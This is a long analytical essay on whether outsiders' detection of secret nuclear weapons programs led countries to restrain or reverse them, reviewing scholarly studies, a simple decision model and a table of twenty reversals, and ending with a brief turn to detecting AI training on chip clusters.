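These results support Miller's argument that a civilian nuclear program makes parallel weapons work harder to overlook. Countries pursuing the bomb also faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a nuclear energy program, compared with 8.9 percent if they did not. But the extra attention seems to have made analysts more alarmed, not more accurate. The figures are only indirect evidence about detection, because an analyst can know that a program exists and still misjudge its progress. Miller warns that the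 declassified assessments may be unrepresentative, for instance if the government has released fewer of its underestimates.

Bollfrass's findings differ from Miller's on two points. Bollfrass found that agencies were more likely to mischaracterize programs that produced nuclear energy, perhaps because large programs are complicated. Bollfrass also found far more underestimates than overestimates, while the sixty assessments Miller used contain nearly equal numbers of each. The two studies used different documents and counting rules, so neither result refutes the other. Under either result, a hidden program could well get further than outsiders think.

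### How states that hid their programs fared

Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) sorts countries by how they sought nuclear weapons. Large powers such as the Soviet Union and China could "sprint" openly because nobody could stop them. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had "shelter" from a stronger state that put other goals ahead of stopping them. Hedgers stopped short of deciding to build a weapon. A country that wanted the bomb but was too weak to sprint and had no shelter had to hide its program.

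Narang found that ten states tried to develop the bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's (2024) review of his book. In an interview for MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang said that most states that hide their programs "get caught along the way," and gave Libya, Iraq and Syria as examples. South Africa succeeded partly because American intelligence had poor coverage of the Southern Hemisphere.

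Narang's figure of one success in ten, which should discourage states from hiding a program, depends on how he classifies the cases. Israel hid its plutonium plant from American visitors and got the bomb, but Narang counts it as sheltered. Counting it as a hider would make two successes in eleven. Detection also didn't always stop a program. South Africa built all six of its bombs after satellites had found its test site.

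Switzer considers Narang's theory a useful rule of thumb but less rigorous than it looks. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, praises Narang's book but objects that it leaves out countries that never seriously considered the bomb, so it cannot explain why most of the world abstained. Narang predicts that many future programs will be secret and says that hiders "are getting smarter." Shaw accepts the prediction, since most of the countries that might still want a bomb are open to outside pressure.

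### Iraq, Syria and other late discoveries

The CIA was still looking for a reactor in Iraq after the country had turned to uranium enrichment. Iraq made the switch after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and it acquired much of the enrichment technology without outsiders noticing. In a 1983 report quoted by Miller, the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor fairly soon.

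Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and its aftermath ended the program. The United States had not gone to war mainly to stop an Iraqi bomb. On the second day of the war, American officials said that air strikes had crippled Iraq's small nuclear program. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) reports that analysts later found the program was much larger and less damaged than officials had said. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have finished a bomb before anyone realized how close it was.

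Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence greatly overestimated Iraq's weapons programs. Bollfrass considers this a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimates. Iraq probably contributed to the error by keeping its capabilities unclear in order to deter Iran.

American officials first learned from Israel about the reactor Syria built with North Korean help, according to *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Israel destroyed it in 2007. Narang told MIT that nobody had expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to try hiding a North Korean reactor above ground, and that Assad "came within weeks of the finish line." Syria would still have needed to make and separate plutonium before it could build a bomb.

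Two years before the bombing, the National Academies called it practically impossible to hide plutonium production, partly because a reactor gives off so much heat. But it gives off that heat only once it is running, so until then analysts have to identify the building as a reactor by other signs.

North Korea's enrichment plant also went undetected until the government showed it to a visiting Stanford professor early in the Obama administration, although American intelligence had noticed the country buying enrichment equipment years before. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA expert, told The New York Times that "we found these at the last moment, if we found them at all."

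The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reached a similar conclusion in January 2014. Its *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* listed the problems it expected monitors to face, including very small arsenals, undeclared facilities and many more countries to watch, and concluded that existing solutions are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist." The board was arguing for new investment against future threats, so its conclusion doesn't measure how well past monitoring worked. Congress ordered a further study, the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021).

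The board's proposed remedy was much broader than the targeted detection of the Cold War. It wanted agencies to collect information on places, businesses, financial flows and individuals, establish "patterns of life" wherever something looked suspicious, and then continuously watch the people of greatest concern. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *Defense Science Board Urges Expanded Global Monitoring* (2014) that the board was asking for more surveillance while others were discussing limits on it.

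According to the Times, the board thought the United States would be more likely to catch scientists and engineers talking, emailing or searching for nuclear technology than to see a weapons plant under construction. Catching them this way would require collecting information about many other people before focusing on a few suspects. That is much closer to mass surveillance than any method known to have exposed the programs in South Korea, Taiwan or Libya, so those successes are little evidence that it is needed or would work.

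### Programs nobody found

All these studies can count only the programs that someone eventually learned about. If a government quietly closed a program that nobody had found, an American forecast that the government would not seek the bomb would even count as correct.

South Africa's bombs might also have stayed out of the record if De Klerk had not disclosed them. After his announcement, the IAEA used old production records to recalculate the enrichment plant's daily output, and inspectors interviewed former workers. They found no evidence of missing bomb uranium, within a margin of just under 25 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so even with full cooperation, inspectors could only narrow the uncertainty to about one bomb's worth of uranium.

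Scholars' lists of nuclear weapons programs grow as evidence emerges. Montgomery and Mount relied on an early version of a list by Christopher Way and a colleague. Way's later version adds Australia, Egypt and Syria to the countries that pursued the bomb, none of which had a nuclear energy program at the time. In 1966, American analysts concluded that neither Australia nor Egypt was seeking nuclear weapons.

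Any programs still missing from the record could make discovery look more important to restraint than it was, because some governments may have ended secret efforts that nobody had found. Narang's count of hiders has the same weakness, because getting caught is one of the main ways a hider becomes known.

There are limits to how much could have been missed. A government that built a bomb in secret would have some reason to reveal it eventually, since a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Large programs also leave many witnesses. The National Academies estimate that even a country experienced in nuclear weapons technology would need at least several hundred people for a completely secret program. Any missed programs were therefore probably small and ended early. If Park had lost interest while South Korea's bomb design effort was still one physicist and a technician, South Korea might now be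 counted among the countries that never tried to build a bomb.

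## Did fear of being caught keep other countries from starting?

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons never started, so there was no secret program to discover. Detection could still have held them back if their leaders expected outsiders to find any weapons work and punish it. Miller has made the fullest case for this kind of deterrence. The argument is about American sanctions, but it also depends on detection, because a threat of sanctions has little force against a government that thinks it won't get caught.

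### Miller's argument about sanctions

Miller (2014) attributes most of the decline in new weapons programs after 1980 to a change in American law. Before the mid-1970s, a friendly government planning to build a bomb could reasonably hope that the president would overlook it. Congress then passed laws, including the Glenn Amendment, that required the United States to cut off military and economic support. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the president cannot simply decline to apply such laws once reliable information shows that a country has done something they forbid. The penalty therefore depends on someone obtaining that information.

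In Miller's theory, a credible threat should deter a state from starting a program only if it depends on the United States for trade, aid, arms or troops. Dependent states have the most to lose, and Miller thinks they are also more sensitive to norms that Washington promotes.

This would also explain why sanctions look so ineffective. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which grew out of the earlier research, Miller found that sanctions against programs already under way had succeeded in only three of twenty-two cases. In a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann compared sanctions to speeding fines. Drivers slow down if they expect to be caught and the fine would hurt. Tickets go mostly to drivers the fine did not deter, so counting tickets doesn't show how many others slowed down. Similarly, a government that starts a weapons program despite the threat of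 sanctions has usually decided that it can bear them.

Sanctions can still work once imposed if the government had misjudged the risk of facing them. South Korea and Taiwan had little reason to expect sanctions because they started their programs before the American sanctions laws existed. Iraq and Iran may have expected sanctions only from the United States. After many other countries joined in, Iraq backed down, and so did Iran for a time.

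In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller tests the theory with data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that after the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The governments that still pursued them were insulated and inward-looking. Miller estimates that the threat of sanctions accounts for most of the decline in new programs.

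However, the test compares dependence and dates, and does not measure how likely governments thought they were to get caught. Miller's later study of nuclear energy comes closer to measuring this. Civilian programs attract outside attention, so if fear of detection matters, countries with reactors should start weapons programs less often than their technical ability would suggest. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant after Miller accounted for wealth and industry.

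Reactors and trained engineers make a bomb easier to build, so the lack of a clear increase suggests that something offsets this advantage. But new programs are rare, so the evidence is limited. The figure for working reactors is based on one case, Argentina, which may not have had a weapons program.

### A simple model of the decision

A simple model can show what deterrence by expected detection requires. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real country. Suppose that a government starts a weapons program if

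V(1 − d·s) > C + d·P

V is the bomb's value to the government, d is the chance that outsiders detect the program in time, and s is the chance that pressure then stops it. C is the cost of the program, and P is the penalty for getting caught. The left side is the bomb's value multiplied by the chance of getting it, since the program succeeds unless outsiders detect it and stop it. The right side is the cost of the program, which the government bears in any case, plus the penalty, which it faces only if outsiders detect the program.

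The cost is 20 in every row of this table.

| Government | V | s | P | d | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent and closely watched | 100 | 0.7 | 50 | 0.8 | 44 | 60 | No |
| Dependent but poorly watched | 100 | 0.7 | 50 | 0.2 | 86 | 30 | Yes |
| Independent and closely watched | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 92 | 28 | Yes |
| Uninterested and unwatched | 15 | 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 20 | No |

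The two dependent governments differ only in their chance of being detected. With these values, a dependent government starts a weapons program if it thinks that chance is below two-thirds. Outsiders watch the independent government as closely as the first dependent government but can do little to it, so even certain detection would not deter it. North Korea was in roughly this position.

Whether a government starts a program depends on what it believes about the risk of detection and the penalty, and it may be wrong about either. It may hold back needlessly because it overestimates foreign intelligence, or it may underestimate the penalty, start a program and later regret it, as South Korea perhaps did.

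The model leaves out the chance that the engineers fail, which Hymans's count of weapons projects suggests is high. If the poorly watched government put its chance of technical success at 30 percent, its expected gain would fall from 86 to about 26, less than the expected loss of 30, and it would not start. But Hymans blames most failures on leaders who interfere with their scientists, and those leaders may be the least likely to expect failure.

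### States that may never have wanted a bomb

According to the demand-side claim, a government with no interest in nuclear weapons would not start a program even if nobody were watching. From outside, it looks the same as a government deterred by fear of detection, since neither has a program or faces sanctions. A long list of countries without weapons programs therefore does not show how many were deterred by that fear.

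Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that few leaders would want the bomb, because its effects are so large, indiscriminate and long-lasting that it is useless for almost any military purpose, and because other governments increasingly regard those that seek it as paranoid. Hymans notes that nuclear restraint continued after the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea and the exposure of Israel's arsenal. If many capable states had been eager for a bomb, one of these shocks might have led more of them to start. But Miller could answer that the American threat was still in place after these shocks.

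Hymans also notes that safeguards were weak until the early 1990s, as Iraq's hidden program showed. A well-informed government in the 1980s would not have feared inspectors much. Dependent states had more reason to fear American intelligence, which knew more about America's allies than about Iraq.

The timing of restraint is a harder problem for Miller's argument. Miller lists twenty-eight countries that had nuclear energy programs but never pursued weapons, and sixteen of them began building their first power reactor before 1976. By then, Belgium, Canada and Italy had gone nearly two decades without pursuing a bomb. A threat that became credible in the late 1970s cannot explain their earlier restraint, although it may have given these countries another reason to continue it. Some of the sixteen had been under other pressure. The United States had threatened West Germany, and the Soviet Union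 used fuel supplies to control its allies' nuclear programs.

Miller's theory is therefore better at explaining why new programs became rarer than why most capable states had already abstained.

### What else changed in the 1970s

Even the decline in new programs has several possible causes. Fuhrmann suggests that the NPT, in force since 1970, may have changed the rules even for countries that had not joined. If so, some of the difference Miller finds between the years before and after 1976 might be due to the treaty rather than to sanctions. Miller found that NPT membership and dependence on the United States each reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb, but agreed that the treaty's effect is difficult to isolate. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started programs between 1970 and 1976, which suggests to Miller that the treaty was not enough by itself. But the treaty was new then,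 and many of the countries that worried Washington had not ratified it. It may have become more effective as more of them joined.

Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, noted that exporters also began coordinating their restrictions on nuclear sales in the mid-1970s. Miller replied in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable that no country firmly aligned with the United States had started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several other countries had. Export restrictions should have affected both groups, but the threat of American sanctions would mainly have affected the aligned countries.

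This is Miller's best evidence, but it fits other theories too. Aligned countries often have American protection, so under Sagan's security model they have less need for a bomb. Many also depend on foreign trade and investment, and Solingen would expect such countries to abstain. Protection was not always enough, since South Korea started its program while American troops were defending the country, though Park had come to doubt that the protection would last.

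A third reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, each superpower knew that if it let its friends build the bomb, the other would let its friends do the same. Both would have ended up with less influence, so they cooperated to stop everyone. Miller disputes Coe's account of how this policy began. But if Coe is right, some countries outside the American sphere may have held back because they feared Moscow, and Miller's measure of dependence on Washington would not capture this.

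### What officials left on record

Historians have few records that would show whether a government was afraid of getting caught. Macdonald objects that Miller often infers what governments thought of a threat from whether they complied with it. A government might believe a threat and still defy it, either for domestic reasons or because it expects to keep its program secret. Miller agreed that more evidence from inside these governments would have improved the book, but said that few documents had been declassified and that language was a barrier.

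Most of the available evidence shows officials worrying about penalties. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss the American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. After North Korea's 2006 test, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even considering a bomb, because it might disrupt their plans for reprocessing. Llewelyn Hughes, whom Miller cites, thinks the industry would resist a weapons program because it would probably end Japan's uranium imports.

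Sweden's reactors used American heavy water, and using them to make a bomb would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the United States would supply the fuel and carry out inspections. According to the historian Thomas Jonter, Sweden unintentionally became dependent on American technology, which gave Washington leverage over Sweden's decision on whether to build a bomb.

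These records do not show Japanese or Swedish officials estimating whether they could hide a program. They may have thought hiding one was too obviously impossible to discuss, or they may never have wanted a bomb enough to consider it. There is clearer evidence that Taiwan feared discovery, because it avoided building a stockpile partly to reduce the risk of exposure, but it had already started its program by then.

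### How states learn about one another

Detection could discourage new programs through reassurance as well as fear of punishment. Inspections can reassure a government that its neighbors are not building a bomb. In the model, this lowers V and can prevent a program even without threats.

In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, Kaplow (2022) argues that each NPT member is willing to comply only as long as the others do. Members are often unsure what the others are doing, so they judge partly by the treaty's track record. Years with few violations make them more confident and so more likely to comply, while a series of violations makes them more likely to cheat. In data from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years.

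The finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that violations caused others to cheat. A dangerous period could lead several governments to seek the bomb for their own reasons. The finding can be consistent with Hymans's observation that restraint survived many shocks. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so their programs did not violate it, and a violation could make a new program more likely without leading many countries to start one.

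If Kaplow is right, detection can have opposite effects on other states. When inspectors look hard and find nothing, governments have a reason to hold back. When inspectors catch a cheat, others may be frightened into complying if the cheat is punished. If it is not, they may learn only that the treaty is failing. An undiscovered violation alarms no one, but a clean record reassures governments only if they believe that inspectors would have found a violation.

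### Are American threats losing force?

A pattern from the 1980s may no longer hold. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models of weapons pursuit, each based on a single period, and tested how well they predicted pursuit in other periods. The results suggest that the causes of proliferation have changed.

The American threat of sanctions was never as automatic as the laws implied. Washington waived its sanctions on Pakistan during the Afghan war. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, Congress let the president waive many of the resulting sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it broadened that authority and made it indefinite, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). A government considering a bomb could reasonably have concluded that the penalty might not last. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven,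 but argues that the United States has threatened and punished governments, including allies, far more often since 1964 than before.

More recent doubts are about whether American sanctions still hurt enough. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, point out that Iran sold more oil to China in 2022 than in 2017, when American sanctions did not restrict those sales. The United States has also lost much of its leverage as a reactor supplier. It supplied only four of the thirty-three foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied nineteen. In 2014 Vietnam refused to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear cooperation. It could refuse because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms.

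In the model, such changes reduce both the penalty (P) and the chance that pressure works (s). Suppose P falls from 50 to 30 and s from 0.7 to 0.4 for the dependent, closely watched government. Its expected gain from starting is then 68 and its expected cost is 44, so it starts. It would start even if detection were certain, because the gain would be 60 and the cost 50.

The assurance problem that Pauly describes affects deterrence too. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Miller argued that the United States had weakened its threat by punishing governments that limited their nuclear programs. Iraq, for example, remained under severe sanctions after it dismantled its weapons programs. If the first government in the table expected to suffer 40 of the 50 penalty points whatever it did, only the other 10 would count against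 starting. Its expected cost would fall from 60 to 28, below its expected gain of 44, and it would start.

Miller suggested giving sanctions relief quickly once a country complies, and consulting Congress more closely before making nuclear deals so that later administrations would be less likely to undo them. The United States could also put nuclear restraint ahead of its other disputes with a country.

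Anderson and colleagues expect that Washington will have to offer more to secure restraint. Their example is an April 2023 agreement in which South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons. In return, the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear matters and to send submarines, bombers and other forces to the region more visibly.

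## How much restraint is left when the detected cases are set aside?

According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and almost all of them later stopped. A rough count suggests that discovery by outsiders prompted only three to six of twenty such reversals. Discovery mattered much more often among the countries that had started a dedicated weapons project.

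### Choosing a list

Scholars disagree about which countries belong in such a count. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that separates three stages on the way to the bomb, including exploring and pursuing it. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Another published summary of Bleek's paper puts the number of countries that launched a program at sixteen.

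The hardest line to draw is between exploring and pursuing. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on Bleek, classifies a country as pursuing the bomb if it has an active program to acquire weapons or gain the ability to build them on short notice, which includes advanced hedging. Hymans counts only states that decided to launch a dedicated effort to get the bomb, and follows Singh and Way's judgments with a few changes. Hymans also warns that "all lists of past nuclear proliferants are quite unreliable."

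Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, provide the most convenient list for this purpose because they date each attempt and list a country's second attempt separately. They took most of their cases from Sagan and counted thirty-one attempts by twenty-seven countries. They added Argentina, although they agree with Hymans that it was not trying to build a bomb. They left out Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it wanted nuclear weapons but apparently never considered investing in the technology. Their dates are also open to question, since they have South Korea's program starting in 1959, more than a decade before Park sought a bomb.

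Twenty of the thirty-one attempts count as reversals. Of the other eleven, nine produced arsenals that still exist, and force ended two, in Iraq and Syria. South Africa counts as a reversal because it gave up the bombs it had built, but it would not count if restraint meant never acquiring them. Monteiro and Debs give no end date for Iran's second program, so the count uses the partial halt of 2003 as the end date.

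### Twenty reversals

The table places each attempt under the relation between detection and restraint that best explains why the work ended. One of the five relations, that fear of discovery kept a country from starting, has no entries because the table lists only countries that made an attempt.

| Attempt | Relation to detection | How sure | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1967–77 | Discovery set off the reversal | High | Taiwan accepted American demands within weeks |
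| Taiwan, 1987–88 | Discovery set off the reversal | High | An informant exposed a secret plant |
| South Korea, 1959–76 | Discovery set off the reversal | Medium | Poor progress and American reassurance also mattered |
| Libya, 1970–2003 | Discovery, or later monitoring | Low | Libya offered to talk before the ship was seized |
| Iran, 1984–2003 | Discovery, or none of the decisive work | Low | The invasion of Iraq is a rival explanation |
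| Algeria, 1983–93 | Discovery, or later monitoring | Low | A secret reactor came to light in 1991, but its purpose is unclear |
| Argentina, 1968–90 | Later monitoring kept a promise | Medium | It may never have wanted a bomb |
| Brazil, 1953–90 | Later monitoring kept a promise | Medium | Outsiders knew of the test shaft years before it closed |
| Sweden, 1954–69 | The ambition was open | High | Swedes argued about the bomb in public |
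| Switzerland, 1946–69 | The ambition was open | Medium | The government publicly favored nuclear arms in 1958 |
| Australia, 1956–61 | The ambition was open | Medium | Australia asked Britain for bombs |
| Australia, 1967–72 | The ambition was open | Low | A planned reactor was public, its possible military use less so |
| South Africa, 1969–91 | No discovery of the decisive work | Medium | Outsiders found the test site but not the bombs |
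| Romania, 1985–93 | No discovery of the decisive work | Medium | A revolution overthrew the government |
| Iran, 1974–78 | No discovery of the decisive work | Medium | A revolution overthrew the Shah |
| Italy, 1957–58 | No discovery of the decisive work | Medium | France left the joint project |
| West Germany, 1957–58 | No discovery of the decisive work | Medium | France left the joint project |
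| Egypt, 1955–67 | No discovery of the decisive work | Low | Defeat by Israel in 1967 left little money |
| Yugoslavia, 1954–61 | No discovery of the decisive work | Low | Tito's reasons for stopping are unclear |
| Yugoslavia, 1974–87 | No discovery of the decisive work | Medium | The project made little progress |

Argentina and Brazil are classed under later monitoring because they made their promise and arranged to check it at the same time. Monteiro and Debs date the end of Argentina's program to a declaration of November 1990, in which the two countries renounced nuclear tests and agreed to draft a system of mutual inspections.

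Reasonable people could disagree about whether detection led to restraint in three of the doubtful cases: Libya, Iran after 1984 and Algeria. The doubts about Egypt, Yugoslavia's first attempt and Australia's second concern other matters and do not affect the detection totals.

| Relation to detection | Doubtful cases assigned to discovery | Doubtful cases assigned elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery set off the reversal | 6 | 3 |
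| Later monitoring kept a promise | 2 | 4 |
| Fear of discovery prevented a start | 0 | 0 |
| The ambition was open | 4 | 4 |
| No discovery of the decisive work | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Discovery therefore set off 30 percent of the reversals on the generous reading and 15 percent on the strict one. The difference depends on how three countries are judged. There are so few cases that moving one changes the share by five percentage points. Counting countries instead of attempts gives five out of sixteen on the generous reading and two out of sixteen on the strict one.

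Bleek's longer list would probably lower the share further. It has four more countries that stopped short of acquiring weapons than Monteiro and Debs's list, and the same number that acquired them. A country that only looked into building a bomb had little for outsiders to discover.

The count measures only discovery, but countries can face pressure without it. South Africa, for example, faced heavy sanctions over policies that were public. The count also understates monitoring because it includes each attempt only once. Nearly all of these countries later accepted inspections, which may be helping them keep many of their promises.

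### Countries that went furthest

A country that studied the bomb for a few years and lost interest counts as much in these totals as one that built a secret plutonium plant. Hymans's list of seventeen dedicated projects is a better guide to the serious attempts. Excluding Iraq, Syria and the nine countries that still have the bomb leaves six: South Korea, Libya, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iran and South Africa. Discovery clearly prompted one of those six reversals and may have prompted three.

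Hymans's list leaves out Taiwan, but Taiwan surely belongs with the serious attempts because it had chosen a warhead design and started a secret separation plant. Adding its two reversals brings the total to eight. Discovery triggered three of these reversals on the strict reading and five on the generous one. Among the other twelve attempts in the table, discovery triggered at most one reversal, Algeria's.

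Reversals without discovery were common mainly among countries that had not gone far toward a bomb. Their leaders may never have been very determined and may have had little to lose by stopping. Small efforts are also hard to find, so few of them could have ended through discovery even if outsiders would have objected. Both explanations are probably true. Miller suggests a third, that the fear of nuclear energy spreading the bomb may have been partly a "self-defeating prophecy" because it led governments to adopt policies to prevent this from the beginning. Export rules and fuel agreements could have discouraged some countries at the exploring stage, before there was anything secret to discover.

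### The demand-side reply

Demand-side scholars can accept that discovery came before the reversals in South Korea and Taiwan and still deny that it explains them. A threat works only if the ruler values what he stands to lose. Solingen argues that both superpowers pressed other countries to forgo nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War, and that many of those countries faced much the same dangers for thirty years. Constant pressure and danger cannot explain why some governments changed course and others did not, so the explanation must include domestic politics, which made some governments more open to outside persuasion.

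On this view, Park gave way because his government had pursued an economic strategy that relied on exports, foreign loans and imported reactors. North Korea's rulers had chosen isolation, so similar knowledge of their program gave the United States much less leverage. Crediting South Korea's reversal to American intelligence would then overlook that the leverage came from a strategy South Korea's own leaders had chosen, and that the intelligence was useful only because of it.

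Solingen makes a strong argument about who yields, but she assumes American pressure was more constant than it was. Washington threatened Taiwan repeatedly but spared Israel after 1969 and Pakistan during the Afghan war. South Korea depended on foreign loans when Park began his program, but his economic aims did not stop him. He gave up the French plant only after the United States learned of his plans and threatened to withhold the loans. His domestic aims made that threat effective, but the United States would not have made it without detecting the program.

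Hymans objects that discovery may get credit for ending programs that would have produced nothing anyway. By Hymans's dates, Libya tried for thirty-three years without getting a bomb, Yugoslavia for thirteen and Brazil for twelve. Hymans blames leaders' meddling, which weak state institutions permit. South Korea's squabbling design team and Libya's nine working centrifuges fit this account. Lack of experience does not explain these failures well, since most countries that began after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years.

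A badly run program can still succeed if it lasts long enough. By Hymans's figures, Pakistan took eighteen years and North Korea twenty-nine. Mismanagement may therefore have helped detection by giving outsiders more time to find a program and apply pressure. But outsiders cannot safely rely on mismanagement, because they cannot know in advance which programs will fail. South Africa, which started in the same decade as Libya and Yugoslavia, needed only five years.

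### What happened when nobody seemed to be looking

Defenders of the coercion argument can answer both Solingen and Hymans by pointing to leaders who promised to stop and then continued in secret. Taiwan is their best example. It broke its 1976 pledge within months and began building a secret separation plant in the 1980s, with Chiang Ching-kuo in power both times. South Africa built all its bombs after promising not to, and Libya kept buying equipment while it sought better relations with the United States.

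If these governments had come to see the bomb as useless, or as too great a risk to trade and loans, they would have had no reason to continue. Their domestic aims did not obviously change between the promise and the new work. They seem to have thought they could keep what they had won by promising and still get the bomb.

The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Officers and scientists may have driven some of Taiwan's violations without Chiang's full support, and Park is not known to have restarted warhead design. Sweden apparently never resumed weapons work, although no foreign government had forced it to stop.

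Detection seems to have mattered most where the ruler who wanted the bomb was still in charge. Of the six reversals that discovery set off or may have set off, four came under a ruler who had been overseeing the program: Park in South Korea, Chiang in Taiwan in 1977, Qaddafi in Libya and Khamenei in Iran. The programs in Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Romania and the Shah's Iran all stopped after a change of government. Solingen's theory explains this second group well, since new rulers brought different supporters and different aims. But Sweden's governing party, Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser and Tito in 1961 all stayed in power as their countries turned away from the bomb, and discovery does not seem to have been the reason.

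### Statistical studies of reversal

In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) examined all states known to have engaged in nuclear weapons activity and tested whether foreign rewards (political, military or economic) and punishments (economic or military) made them more likely to stop. Mehta found that outside inducements mattered a great deal. In Mehta's theory, negotiators do best when they offer rewards, including some that let leaders save face, and threaten sanctions at the same time, with military force as a possibility in the background. Mehta also found evidence that a change of leader affects the chance that a state will stop. In Iran, the election of President Hassan Rouhani in 2013 gave negotiators an opening that led to the 2015 agreement.

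In a talk summarized by NSI, a research company, Mehta said that external factors are the reason most weapons programs no longer exist. This is consistent with the low count for discovery, because many external factors can work without a secret program being exposed. An alliance or an offer of trade can influence a government whose nuclear ambitions are already known. But Mehta also described a common sequence that begins with detection, in which the United States or another developed country notices a program and then negotiates or imposes sanctions.

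Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* objects that the book's data record only whether sanctions existed, so a ban on a few individuals counts the same as cutting a whole industry off from world trade. The review also objects that Mehta does not test whether the threat of force makes governments want the bomb in the first place.

*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) takes up that second problem and views threats less favorably. Using data from 1945 to 2012, Petrovics examined whether each kind of policy was followed by reversal or by faster weapons work. Lasting commitments to cooperate, such as defense or nuclear energy agreements, did most to encourage reversal. Coercive policies sometimes worked but carried the greatest risk of backfiring. Petrovics argues that governments also judge from a policy how dangerous their surroundings are. A sanction makes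 the bomb more expensive, but it also signals hostility, which gives a government a reason to want one.

The two studies partly address different questions. Mehta's theory is about combining rewards and threats, whereas Petrovics tries to isolate the effect of each policy. Petrovics also counts small steps away from a weapon as reversal, so the results may not apply to giving up a program altogether. South Korea fits both studies, since the United States threatened to withhold loans and also showed that it would defend the country. Taiwan is hard for Petrovics to explain, because it gave way in 1988, after the United States had ended their defense treaty.

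If Petrovics is right, detection may matter less than the coercion argument suggests. A government has to know about a violation to punish it, but it can offer an alliance or an energy agreement without knowing about any secret work. Such an offer could lead a ruler to close a program that nobody had found. But an alliance doesn't always prevent a program, since Park began South Korea's while he had an alliance and American troops. The country making the offer would also need some way to check that the work had stopped.

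Another statistical model, described by the Rising Powers Initiative, allows for countries moving both toward and away from nuclear weapons. In this model, being able to build a bomb makes a country more likely to pursue weapons but also more likely to reverse course, since restarting later would be easier. South Korea's move to hedging after 1976 fits this. The model also shows the nonproliferation regime discouraging countries from starting programs but making those that already have one less likely to give it up. That may be the same selection effect that Miller found with sanctions.

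All this work uses the same few cases and the same disputed lists. Mehta acknowledges that the number of cases is small. With perhaps twenty reversals, no model can reliably separate the effects of sanctions, aid, alliances, military threats and new leaders. The data also leave out any programs that nobody found.

### What each side should concede

Demand-side scholars should concede that restraint in South Korea and Taiwan depended on detection. Domestic aims help explain why American threats worked there, but neither government showed any sign of giving up its route to plutonium until it was caught. These scholars should also concede that no ruler running one of the eight serious attempts gave it up before outsiders had found at least part of it. Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Africa gave up their projects without being forced to by discovery, but only under later leaders. A theory of what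 rulers want is therefore a good guide to which countries will start and which successors will stop, but it offers little reassurance about a determined ruler still in office.

Discovery did not set off most known reversals, even if every doubtful case is counted as one that it did. Those who stress coercion should not treat South Korea and Taiwan as typical, since both were unusually dependent on the country that caught them. Nor should they credit outsiders with the restraint of a country such as Sweden merely because outsiders might have objected if it had decided to build nuclear weapons.

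## What could be detected in AI development?

The United States could follow South Korea's and Taiwan's weapons work by watching a few targets, because a plutonium bomb required a reprocessing plant and both countries looked for one abroad. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large cluster of specialized chips that a company uses to train a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other data to gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

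A small country's order for a reprocessing plant was suspicious in itself, but a chip cluster has obvious civilian uses. The chips that train a new model can also run an old one for customers, so outsiders who find a cluster still have to learn what its chips are doing.

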